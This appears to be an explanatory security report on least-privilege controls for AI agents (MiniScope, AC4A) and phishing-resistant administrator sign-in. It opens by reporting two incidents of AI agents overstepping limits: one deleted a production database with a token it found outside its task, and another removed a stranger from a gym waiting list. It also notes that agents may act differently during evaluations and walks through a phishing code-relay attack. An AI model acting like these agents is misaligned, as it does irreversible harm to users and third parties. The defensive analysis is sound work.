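An AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding program, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing changes. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched the code, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it.

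Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post from PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. The token allowed the deletion because it gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make clear which kind to choose.

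Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, whereas a deletion through the web dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours. An operator therefore cannot classify an operation as reversible without knowing which route an agent will use. The command also made the backups appear unavailable. Railway recovered the data, as PocketOS's founder announced on 27 April according to Tom's Hardware. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too. Abdelwahab is writing for a company with a reputation to protect, but his account includes several admissions against its interest.

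If PocketOS had mapped the agent's role from its assigned task, the entry would have listed only staging. But the agent could read files containing the token, so it could reach everything the token controlled. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production database, however badly the agent misjudged its task. Instructions to the agent would have protected it much less.

### The gym booking

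In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man, identified only as Andrew, who had asked the agent program OpenClaw to book gym classes for him. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) retells the story. The agent found a way to book several weeks ahead, well beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had removed the person in first place as a test. According to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*, when Andrew asked the agent to undo this, it said it could not.

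Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tested it by removing a stranger from the waiting list. Andrew had brought up the list himself, so Entrepreneur goes too far in calling the removal completely unprompted. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says more carefully that he did not explicitly approve how the agent pursued his request. Removing one person would have moved him only from fourth to third.

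The gym presumably meant signed-in customers to control only their own bookings, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one customer from cancelling another's reservation. Any customer could have done this without an agent, but few would have looked for the flaw. A policy analyser would probably not have found it, because a booking system needs permission to change everyone's reservations. The gym's software supplier could have found it by signing in as one test customer and trying to cancel another's booking.

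The agent could remove people from the list but could not put them back. An administrator who classifies an effect as reversible should record who can reverse it. If only staff can restore a booking, the change may last until someone notices it.

### Deriving permissions from a plan

MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues' system, is designed to automatically find the smallest set of permissions for an agent's task. It uses OAuth scopes, the named limits on what a token allows. MiniScope places one scope above another in a hierarchy if the first allows all the operations of the second and more. The agent submits a plan of the operations it intends to carry out, and MiniScope works out which scopes the plan needs.

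Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation might seem sufficient, but several scopes often allow the same operation. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which it either grants a scope or does not:

minimise the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes v

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope grants scope v and 0 otherwise. The granted scopes must cover every operation in the plan. The penalty for granting a scope is the number of operations it allows.

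This cost can favour the wrong answer because it counts operations shared between scopes twice. Suppose a plan needs operations a and b. One scope allows a, c, d and e, and another allows b, c, d and f. Their combined cost is 8, although they allow only six different operations. MiniScope would instead choose a single scope that allows those six and a seventh, because it costs 7, and the agent would get an operation it didn't need. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost model. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that they do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two sets of scopes could have the same cost but allow different operations, such as reading contacts in one and reading files in the other, and someone would have to decide which was less harmful.

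After the calculation, the user approves or refuses any new permissions. MiniScope keeps the real credentials, gives the agent a temporary session token, and checks every call before forwarding it. If an attacker's text causes the agent to try to delete an email, the call fails unless the user has granted a scope that allows deletion.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for the ten applications. They also had five language models choose the permissions, giving each model the plan and a list of what every scope allows. The test counted MiniScope's own answer as the best set, so the results are better evidence of the models' weaknesses than of MiniScope's accuracy. The three commercial models found that set in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20% to 34%. When tasks involved several applications, GPT 5's choices allowed 1.12 times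 as many operations as MiniScope's, and Qwen 3's allowed 2.19 times as many. MiniScope's permission calculations and checks added 1% to 6% to the running time.

The researchers also examined the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other services. For each connector, they compared the operations its requested permissions allowed with those allowed by the smallest set of permissions that would support its tools. Six connectors requested more access than their tools needed.

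| Connector | Operations allowed by its request | Operations allowed by the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's interface described its Gmail and calendar connectors as read-only, but their permissions allowed it to change and delete emails and events. The excess permissions in Claude's Google Drive connector came from an optional scope. These findings date from late 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since. The comparison is still the most practical part of the study, because an operator can repeat it for any service that documents its scopes.

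MiniScope cannot prevent an agent from causing harm within a scope the user has granted. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send it to the wrong person. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope usually names a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, but does not restrict the recipient or the amount.

### Permissions over resources

AC4A, an access control system for agents (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), works at this finer level. Each permission is defined as an action on a particular resource. For example, a user can let an agent read only the June 2026 entries in a calendar. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission for a year includes its months and days.

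When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs, including details such as dates. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. For an agent that uses a web browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see or use. The same permission applies whether the agent reaches the calendar through a call or a browser.

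Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. In the booking, the agent had permission to read a calendar for June, and AC4A blocked it from reading July or adding an event in June. AC4A then blocked the flight purchase until the user allowed that specific booking, and blocked access to the credit card until the user allowed that too. These demonstrations show that the design can work, but the researchers triggered the forbidden requests on purpose and did not measure how often AC4A makes mistakes.

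AC4A relies on the application's description of its own operations. If a calendar's description lists only January for a call that returns events up to mid-February, AC4A will let the agent see the extra weeks. Any part of a web page that the configuration does not mention stays visible. Sharma and Grossman think the most significant practical limitation is the work of writing and maintaining these descriptions.

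The permissions can also be too broad. If a user lets an agent change one event on a certain day, the agent may also be able to delete another event that day, and the permission lasts until someone removes it. AC4A can't directly express a limit such as purchases under $200, and the invoicing company would want a similar limit on refunds.

Neither system would reliably have prevented the two incidents. PocketOS's agent found a token in a file and sent its command straight to Railway, so the command would have bypassed a checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues assume that a service's operations behave as specified, but the gym's did not. AC4A could have blocked the cancellation if someone had described each reservation as a separate resource and allowed the agent to change only Andrew's. The user or the gym would have had to anticipate that danger first.

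### Testing what remains possible

An operator could test an agent on many realistic tasks to check whether it does anything harmful, but good behaviour in a test does not remove any of the agent's permissions. Such tests are still useful because agents do not reliably restrain themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in over 30% of cases.

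Suppose the deployment agent completes 500 test releases without touching the database. If each release carries the same independent chance of harm, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.6%. At 50 releases a week, a rate just below that would produce a harmful release roughly every three weeks. Real use may also differ from the tests, since an attacker will look for inputs that the testers did not try. The engineer would have to repeat the tests for each new model. The joint guidance adds that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. A test of PocketOS's agent would have revealed the danger only if it had included both a mismatched credential and a stray token.

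Zhou and Zhang recommend examining which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as the agent's observed behaviour. The engineer can check for these effects without the language model. In an isolated copy of the service, they would use the deployment agent's credential to try to delete the database, which should fail. They would then try to release an update job that creates an empty table. If the table appears, the indirect path is open, whether or not the agent would use it.

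The engineer should also confirm that an ordinary release still works, because people who meet unnecessary refusals may restore the old, broad role. Another test is to withdraw a permission while the agent is running. In one scenario in the joint guidance, a customer-support agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions made when it started, and an attacker uses them to reach account-management functions. If the invoicing company's agent can still use the withdrawn permission, it can do more than the current rules allow.

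## Phishing-resistant sign-in for administrators

Narrow roles for agents protect the invoicing company only while its administrator's account is secure. Anyone who can sign in as the administrator can restore the deployment agent's old role, approve a new agent template or create another payment key. Attackers often get in by phishing, which means posing as a trusted site or person to obtain someone's credentials. Multifactor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful, but its most familiar forms fail when a fake site relays everything the user types to the real site.

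### How a fake site relays a code

Suppose the company's real sign-in page is at login.invoices.example, and an attacker sets up a copy at login-invoices.example. The administrator gets a text message about an expiring password and follows its link to the copy. The rest can take less than a minute:

1. The administrator types their password, and the attacker's program enters it on the real page.
2. The identity provider accepts the password and texts a code to the administrator's phone.
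3. The fake page asks for the code. The administrator types it, and the program enters it on the real page.
4. The identity provider opens a session for the attacker.

A sign-in code sent to an administrator's phone shows that someone has access to the phone, but not which page they typed the code into. Codes generated on the phone by an authenticator app have the same weakness. They typically change every 30 to 60 seconds, which gives a phishing program enough time to relay one to the real sign-in page.

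With push approval, the user taps "Yes" on their phone instead of entering a code. The attacker's sign-in triggers the request, and the administrator approves it, thinking it is for their own sign-in. Some services require the user to match a number shown on the sign-in page, but the fake page can copy the number.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4; Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current rules for sign-in. NIST calls a sign-in method phishing-resistant if it keeps secrets and valid codes from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance. Methods that require the user to type in a code do not qualify, because typing does not tie the code to a particular session.

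### Registering and using a passkey

A passkey replaces the code with a digital signature that works for only one site. WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines the exchange between the site's server, the user's browser and an authenticator, which is the device or software that holds the passkey. Registration has five steps:

1. The server sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, and a site identifier, which is the domain name that the passkey will belong to.
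2. The browser checks that the site identifier matches the page's own domain or a parent of it.
3. The authenticator asks the user for a touch, and usually a PIN or fingerprint. It then creates a key pair: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see.
4. The authenticator returns the public key. The browser adds the challenge and the page's origin, meaning the address from which it loaded the page.
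5. The server checks the reply and stores the public key with the user's account.

At each later sign-in, the server sends a new challenge. The browser again checks the site identifier, and the authenticator signs the reply:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ hash(client data))

The symbol ‖ means the authenticator joins the two items before signing them. The browser reports the challenge and the origin in the client data. The authenticator data contains a hash of the site identifier and several flags. The "user present" flag means someone interacted with the authenticator, for example by touching it. The "user verified" flag means the authenticator also checked a PIN, fingerprint or face.

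The server accepts the sign-in only if all of these checks succeed:

- The challenge is the one it has just sent.
- The origin is on its list of permitted addresses.
- The site identifier is its own.
- The required flags are set.
- The signature matches the stored public key.

According to NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to the guidelines, servers must inspect the "user verified" flag. If the flag is not set, a passkey counts as only one factor, since a thief could sign in by touching a stolen key. The PIN or fingerprint stays on the user's device. The guidelines allow at most ten consecutive wrong PINs, so a thief cannot keep guessing. Someone who steals the server's database gets only public keys, which cannot create signatures.

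### Relaying a passkey sign-in

An attacker with a copied sign-in page can get a challenge from the real identity provider and send it to the administrator's browser. The challenge is not secret, but the attacker also needs a valid signature for it.

| Attacker's attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Request a signature for login-invoices.example | The authenticator has no passkey for that site |
| Request a signature for login.invoices.example | The browser refuses because the page is on another domain |
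| Obtain a signature from another page and change the origin in it | The server finds that the signature no longer matches |
| Send a signature from an earlier sign-in | The server finds the wrong challenge |

The browser's domain check stops an ordinary phishing relay before the authenticator signs anything. Even an administrator who trusts the fake page and has already typed their password has no code to give away.

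The server's origin check matters when an attacker controls a subdomain of the real site. Suppose the company chose the parent domain, invoices.example, as its site identifier, and later abandoned a page at old.invoices.example. An attacker who took over that page could request a signature, and the browser would allow it because the page belongs to the parent domain. The server would still reject the sign-in if it permitted only the real sign-in page's origin, but not if the developer had set it to accept every address under the parent domain.

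These checks work only if the browser is uncompromised and the company controls its domain. Malicious software in the browser could report a false origin. An attacker who took over the company's domain registrar account could direct login.invoices.example to their own server and obtain a valid certificate for it. The fake page would then have the right domain name and pass every check. The registrar account therefore needs protection as strong as the cloud account's.

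To sign in on a laptop with a passkey stored on a phone, an administrator uses the phone to scan a QR code displayed on the laptop. This gives attackers another opportunity, because they could try to send the administrator a QR code from a computer in another country. WebAuthn's usual method also requires the two devices to detect each other by Bluetooth, and NIST says that this need for physical proximity reduces the danger.

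### Security keys, synced passkeys and smart cards

A device-bound passkey never leaves the hardware that created it. That hardware may be a protected chip inside a laptop or phone, or a security key, which is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly. Software copies a synced passkey to the user's other devices through a cloud service, such as the one that backs up their phone. Smart cards, which US government staff have used for years, are plastic cards with a chip that holds a key.

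| | Device-bound passkey | Synced passkey | Smart card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software copy the private key? | No | Yes, through the sync service | No |
| What the signature is tied to | The site's domain name | The site's domain name | One encrypted connection |
| After loss of the device | Use a second registered key | Restore it to a new device | Get a new card from the issuer |
| Main difficulty | Every user needs a spare | The sync account becomes a way in | The operator has to run or buy an issuing system |

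The smart card's signature covers messages unique to its encrypted connection with the server. If an attacker relayed the signature, it would fail because the attacker's connection to the server would be different, even if the attacker had a false certificate in the company's name. NIST considers this more secure than tying a signature to a domain name, though it accepts both as phishing-resistant. An issuer can also revoke a card centrally, whereas a passkey belongs to one site and has no central revocation list. Using one identity provider for many applications reduces the number of passkeys an administrator has to remove.

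Synced passkeys protect against fake sites as well as device-bound ones do, because the browser makes the same checks. Their weakness is the cloud account that stores the copies. An attacker who took over an administrator's personal cloud account through account recovery might be able to restore the passkeys to a new phone. Some services also let users share passkeys with other people.

The guidelines require synced keys to be stored encrypted and accessed only with multifactor authentication. For federal staff, they also require agency-managed accounts and controls that keep keys off unauthorised devices. The invoicing company could likewise allow work passkeys only in company-managed accounts.

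### What NIST requires

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, another part of the guidelines, defines three levels of sign-in. The first allows a password alone, while the second and third (AAL2 and AAL3) require two factors.

| Requirement | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing resistance | The service must offer it as an option | Mandatory |
| Private key that software cannot copy | Not required | Mandatory |
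| Synced passkeys | Allowed, with conditions | Forbidden |
| A deliberate action by the user at sign-in | Recommended | Mandatory |
| Longest session before signing in again | 24 hours recommended | 12 hours mandatory |
| Longest period of inactivity | 1 hour recommended | 15 minutes recommended |

A password with a texted code can therefore meet AAL2, as long as the service also offers a phishing-resistant option. NIST sets a stricter rule for federal agencies, which must require phishing-resistant sign-in from staff, contractors and partners who use federal information systems. The guidelines are voluntary for private companies. A company that wants to claim AAL3 formally also needs authenticators that have passed a government test of their cryptography.

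At the invoicing company, the administrator and the engineer should meet AAL3 by using a security key with a PIN. Both can cause damage that nobody could fully undo, and two keys each would cost little compared with that damage. The contractor should also use a phishing-resistant method, because code from a stolen repository account might reach production if the engineer missed something in review. A synced passkey in a managed account would be reasonable for the support worker if the payment processor limits refunds. If the support worker later gains permission to export every customer's records, they should switch to a security key.

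### Evidence from Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare

Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have published evidence from real attacks between 2018 and 2022. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018. They matched lists of stolen credentials and suspected bot activity with Google's sign-in records to identify challenges, which are requests for extra proof such as a texted code. They found 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to targeted attackers, who had chosen particular victims.

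The researchers calculated a prevention rate for each method:

prevention rate = 1 − (challenges passed ÷ total challenges)

| Method | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | 100% ± 1% | 96% ± 1% | 76% ± 6% |
| Approval on a phone | 100% ± 1% | 99% ± 1% | 90% ± 9% |
| Authenticator app code | 100% ± 3% | 94% ± 7% | Too few cases |
| Last sign-in location | 100% ± 28% | 10% ± 2% | Too few cases |
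| Security key | 100% ± 25% | 100% ± 28% | Two attacks, both blocked |

Phone approvals did better than texted codes against phishers. The researchers think this is because the approval request showed the location and type of device signing in, so users could notice something wrong. The prevention rate also counts attackers who skipped a challenge or gave up. Phishers skipped 38% of the texted-code challenges, and an attacker targeting the invoicing company's administrator would probably try harder. The column for targeted attacks is therefore more relevant to privileged accounts.

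Google's *New research* (2019), a blog post about the study, states that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. But the study's sample contained only two targeted attacks on accounts with security keys, and the wide error margins for bots and phishing also indicate small samples. WebAuthn's domain checks are a better reason than these percentages to expect security keys to work.

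The study also measured inconvenience by how often users passed a challenge. Those who already used two-factor authentication and were on a familiar device or network passed 67% of security-key challenges and 82% of texted-code challenges. Almost everyone who tried their key succeeded, so the failures came from skipping or abandoning the challenge. Some of those users may not have had the key with them.

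Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, examined business accounts in Microsoft's identity provider from April to September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sign-ins to find compromised accounts. The researchers then estimated the total for all accounts:

estimated total = compromised accounts found ÷ share of all compromised accounts that the review caught

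The specialists found 1,525 compromised accounts that had multifactor authentication. The review caught an estimated 2.6% of such cases, so the estimated total is about 59,000. The compromise rate was 0.0079% with multifactor authentication and 1.0071% without it, a 99.22% reduction in risk. The paper also reports that over 99.99% of accounts with multifactor authentication remained secure, but this is less impressive than it sounds, since about 99% of accounts without it did too.

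A second part of the study looked at 7,861 accounts with multifactor authentication whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. The extra factor stopped the attackers in 98.56% of cases. The paper reports this as a reduction in risk, but the figure is the proportion of attacks that failed, with no comparison group. Texted codes failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1%.

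These results strongly support using some form of multifactor authentication. They don't show how well security keys work, because the study gives no separate figure for them. Organisations that turned on multifactor authentication may also have been more careful in other ways, which would make it look more effective than it is.

Cloudflare (2022), an internet security company, describes a phishing attack on its employees. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 of them received text messages within a minute. The messages linked to a copy of Cloudflare's sign-in page, on a domain the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page immediately sent each password entered to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram, then asked for a code from an app.

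Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on a phishing page. The attacker tried the passwords on the real login page but couldn't sign in, because every Cloudflare application required a security key. The company's logs recorded the correct passwords followed by a failure at the second factor. Cloudflare found no sign that the attacker had entered any of its systems. A very similar attack breached Twilio, a communications company, at around the same time.

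Cloudflare sells some of the security products it credits in its account, and one incident is not enough to establish a success rate. The incident is still unusually clear evidence, because the passwords had already failed to protect the accounts and the keys stopped the sign-ins. The fake page would also have offered remote-control software to anyone who got past the code prompt. A security key would not have prevented an employee from installing it, although Cloudflare says its other protections would have.

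More recent evidence shows that attackers still find password theft worthwhile. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it worked with Microsoft to disrupt RaccoonO365, a criminal business that sold phishing as a service and targeted Microsoft 365 credentials. Such services let attackers buy a convincing fake page instead of building one. The operation did not compare sign-in methods, so it does not show how well passkeys prevent password theft.

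### Closing the weaker routes

A security key gives little protection against phishing if the account also accepts a phishable method, such as a texted code. The attacker can select the texted-code option on the real sign-in page and display a message on the fake page that security keys are temporarily unavailable. When the administrator types the code into the fake page, the attacker relays it to the real one and signs in.

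Google's system in the 2019 study limited this kind of downgrade. It selected the strongest challenge that the account's owner should have been able to answer, and did not offer a weaker type if that challenge was failed. Doerfler and colleagues acknowledge that this locked out some legitimate users until they returned to a trusted device or network.

The invoicing company can close the weaker routes in this order:

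1. List every way to sign in to each privileged account. Include local accounts at the cloud provider, payment processor and registrar, and old email programs that accept only a password.
2. Give each privileged user two security keys, and have them register both in person with someone who knows them. The administrator can request attestation, a signed statement of an authenticator's make and capabilities, to confirm that a passkey is device-bound.
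3. Check that both keys work, and store the spare somewhere else.
4. Set the identity provider to require a phishing-resistant method and user verification for privileged roles in every application.
5. Remove texted codes, app codes, push approvals and password-only sign-in from those accounts.
6. Require an existing key before anyone can add another, and notify the user of every change.
7. Try each old method from a new browser. All of them should fail.

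Registering the keys before removing the old methods reduces the risk of a lockout. The final test matters because the identity provider's settings may not apply to local accounts. A Russian group got into Microsoft through an old test account in 2023, which shows that a single exception can lead to a breach. If an outside service doesn't support security keys, the company could put it behind its identity provider, move to another supplier, or accept an app code as a temporary exception with an owner and an end date.

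Attackers can bypass phishing-resistant sign-in by phoning the help desk and persuading staff to reset an administrator's key, or by using a poorly protected emergency account. Key resets and emergency accounts therefore need their own controls.

### Intrusions that do not begin with sign-in

Even perfect sign-in would leave other ways into the company's systems. Verizon's 2026 annual report on data breaches covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, 31% of breaches began when attackers exploited a software vulnerability, up from 20% the year before. Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that credential abuse accounted for 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says stolen credentials were not the most common route for the first time in the report's 19 years.

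The fall in credential abuse does not show that strong sign-in has become less useful. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon's analysis included more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, but that part of the fall came from Verizon starting to count separately cases of pretexting, where an attacker deceives someone with an invented story. Removing security keys would also make credential theft easier again.

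The 13% is also not the share of breaches that passkeys would prevent. Some stolen credentials are API keys, which passkeys don't protect, and an attacker who enters through a software flaw may steal an administrator's password afterwards. The figures do show that roughly three in ten breaches began without the attacker needing to sign in. A flaw that let a stranger run commands on the invoicing application's server would give the stranger the application's access to customers' invoices, whatever key the administrator used, so the engineer also has to install security updates promptly.

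### What strong sign-in means for agents

Agents get their authority from people, so the security of an administrator's sign-in affects agents too. A security key on the administrator's account makes it hard for a phisher to pose as the administrator and create an agent or widen an existing agent's role.

Strong sign-in does not prevent an administrator from granting an agent too much access, or the agent from using that access wrongly. If a properly signed-in administrator allows the support agent to make unlimited refunds, a customer can still trick the agent with a false note on an invoice. The incident agent can still restore the wrong backup. Each agent already has its own permissions, so neither has to get past the administrator's security key.

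An agent that works in the administrator's browser is more dangerous because, once the administrator has signed in, it may be able to use the open session to do anything the administrator could. The passkey's signature covers a challenge and a site, but not the changes that follow. Some services require another signature before a sensitive change, but the administrator often sees only a request to touch the key, so an agent that controls the page could start one change while the administrator believes they are approving another.

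NIST explains that requiring a deliberate action, such as touching a security key, makes it harder for malicious software on a computer to use the key without its owner's knowledge. The same applies to an agent running on that computer. An agent that searches files for credentials, as PocketOS's agent did, could not find a security key's private key in those files or press the button on the device. But it could still use a session token that the administrator's browser had saved after sign-in.

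## Remote access, stolen sessions and account recovery

A security key protects an administrator's account only during sign-in, and only on access routes that require the key. An attacker may get around it by finding a remote access route with a weaker check, stealing the session created after a legitimate sign-in, or claiming to have lost the key and persuading the company to issue a replacement.

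### From a laptop to production

Suppose the invoicing company's administrator works from home and needs to change a setting on a production server. They could use the cloud provider's web console, a website with controls for servers, storage and permissions. They could also connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that lets the laptop contact servers on the company's private network. An access gateway checks the user, and often the device, then connects them to only one application or server. Through a VPN or a gateway, the administrator can open an SSH connection, an encrypted link for running commands on the server.

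| Route | Where to require the security key | Common way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Web console | The identity provider and the cloud account's original owner login | A local console account with only a password |
| VPN | The VPN's sign-in, and again at each sensitive system | A database that trusts anyone on the private network |
| Access gateway | The identity provider, before the gateway opens a connection | A server that also accepts direct connections |
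| SSH | The service that issues SSH certificates | An old key that the server still accepts |

Even if a VPN requires strong sign-in, malicious software on a connected laptop may be able to contact every machine on the private network, including some protected only by a shared password. A gateway limits this risk by connecting the user only to the systems they requested. Both VPNs and gateways can be reached from the internet, so a flaw in their software could let an attacker in without signing in.

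### SSH certificates, managed devices and recorded gateways

In older SSH setups, an engineer copies each user's public key to a list on every server. The server accepts logins with the matching private key until someone removes the public key from the list, so a contractor's key can keep working for years.

With SSH certificates, each server trusts a certificate authority, a service that vouches for users' keys for a limited time:

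1. The engineer's laptop creates a new key pair.
2. The engineer signs in to the identity provider with their security key.
3. The certificate authority signs a certificate that contains the public key, the account names the engineer may use and an expiry time, perhaps eight hours away.
4. The server checks the authority's signature, the account name and the time. The laptop proves that it holds the private key by signing data unique to that connection.

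A certificate can also restrict the engineer to one command or to connections from one network. Because the certificate expires, a thief who copies it and the private key in the afternoon cannot open a new connection the next morning. However, servers normally check the expiry time only when a connection begins, so the company needs a separate limit on how long connections stay open. It also has to delete the old lists of keys, or the certificates will only add another way in. The certificate authority's key could open every server, so it needs at least as much protection as the administrator's account.

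A managed device is one whose settings, updates and security software the company controls. The gateway can require a certificate installed only on managed laptops, and refuse an unknown computer even if its user has the right security key. This makes malicious software on the administrator's computer less likely but does not rule it out.

Some gateways also record the commands people type or the contents of their screens. Recordings help investigators work out what happened, but they would not have stopped an agent from deleting a database in nine seconds. They are complete only if the servers refuse connections that don't come through the gateway. The company should store recordings where the people and agents recorded cannot delete them, and restrict who can view them, since they may show passwords and customers' data.

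### The Change Healthcare intrusion

Change Healthcare handles claims and payments for much of the US health system. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told the Senate Finance Committee how criminals attacked Change Healthcare that year. On 12 February, they used stolen credentials to enter a Citrix portal that gave staff remote access to desktop computers. The portal did not require multifactor authentication. The intruders moved through other systems and copied data. Nine days after entering, they released ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment.

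The company did not yet know how the attackers had got in, so it cut all connections to Change's data centres. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some medical practices struggled to pay their staff. By 26 April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers in early payments and interest-free loans. Witty decided to pay the ransom. The company also replaced thousands of laptops, changed its credentials and rebuilt the data centre network.

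UnitedHealth already required multifactor authentication company-wide, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024), so the portal should have had it. MPR News' *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication* (2024) reports that, at the time of the hearing, the company was still trying to find out why the server lacked it. An operator therefore has to test its remote sign-in points as well as write a policy for them. At the invoicing company, the engineer could list every address that accepts remote sign-ins and try signing in to each one from an outside computer with only a correct password.

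A second factor would probably have stopped the criminals from using the stolen credentials at that portal, although Witty does not say in his account how they obtained them. The lack of one does not explain how they spread from one portal to so many systems. Narrower access behind the portal might have contained them. They were inside for nine days before the ransomware revealed their presence.

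### Why a stolen session works without the passkey

After sign-in, a website sends the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every request. In a white paper for the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, Weeden and Ho explain that an ordinary session cookie is a bearer token, so a thief can use it from another computer until it expires. The thief does not need the passkey because the site asks for it only at sign-in.

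Some attackers steal cookies by relaying a sign-in through a fake page. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign of this kind from 14 to 16 April 2026. The campaign targeted more than 35,000 users in 26 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Warns of Global Phishing Campaign Stealing Authentication Tokens* (2026), though not all of them necessarily lost their accounts. Passkeys would have blocked this kind of relay.

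Passkeys do not help if malicious software is already on the laptop. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Google's Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) describe programs that read cookies from the browser's files and memory, or wait for the user to sign in and then take the new ones. Criminals bundle and sell the stolen cookies. According to the paper, software alone cannot reliably prevent this theft on any operating system.

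Shorter sessions reduce the damage from a stolen session cookie. Under the 12-hour limit that NIST sets for its highest level of sign-in, a cookie stolen after one hour could work for another 11 hours. An inactivity limit might not end the session sooner, because the thief's requests count as activity.

### Signing each request

Proof of possession makes a stolen token useless by itself. The server ties the token to a public key, and the client, meaning the program that uses the token, has to show that it holds the matching private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a standard way to do this for OAuth tokens:

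1. The client creates a key pair and signs its request for a token. The signed message includes the public key.
2. The server that issues the token ties it to that public key.
3. For every later request, the client sends the token with a new signed proof.
4. The receiving server checks the signature and confirms that the proof's key is the one tied to the token. It also checks that the other details match the request and that the proof is recent.

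The proof has this form:

proof = Sign(private key, method ‖ address ‖ time ‖ unique number ‖ hash(token) ‖ nonce)

The method is the type of web request, such as fetching or submitting data. The nonce is an unpredictable value that the server can require. A thief who finds one of the invoicing company's DPoP tokens in a log cannot create a valid proof for it. A proof copied from a request to read an invoice will not work at the address for refunds. Servers can also remember the unique numbers and reject a proof sent twice.

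DPoP does not sign the contents of a request, such as the amount of a refund, and relies on the encrypted connection to protect them. Malicious code inside the client can use the client's key to sign anything. It could also create proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker for later use, which is why a server may require a nonce.

Both the server that issues tokens and the service that accepts them must support DPoP. Weeden and Ho note that FAPI 2.0, a set of security rules used in open banking, requires tokens to be tied to their sender, and that DPoP is one way to comply. NIST recommends it for both people and programs. The invoicing company could adopt it for its own application's tokens, but not for a payment processor that accepts only a fixed API key.

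### Device-bound browser sessions

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) apply the same idea to browser cookies. At sign-in, the browser creates a key pair in the laptop's security chip and gives the website the public key. The website then issues a cookie that lasts perhaps a few minutes. When the cookie expires, the browser signs a new challenge to get another. The browser does not sign every request, so a stolen cookie still works until it expires, but the thief cannot renew it.

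Browser support for device-bound session credentials is recent and incomplete. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that Google accounts would use them by default in Chrome on Windows. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, reports a gradual release on Macs from Chrome 147, with some users left without the feature for comparison. Corbado, a vendor of sign-in tools, found on 3 October 2026 that Edge had added support, Firefox's developer opposed the design, and Apple had announced nothing for Safari. The specification was still an early draft when W3C published *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025).

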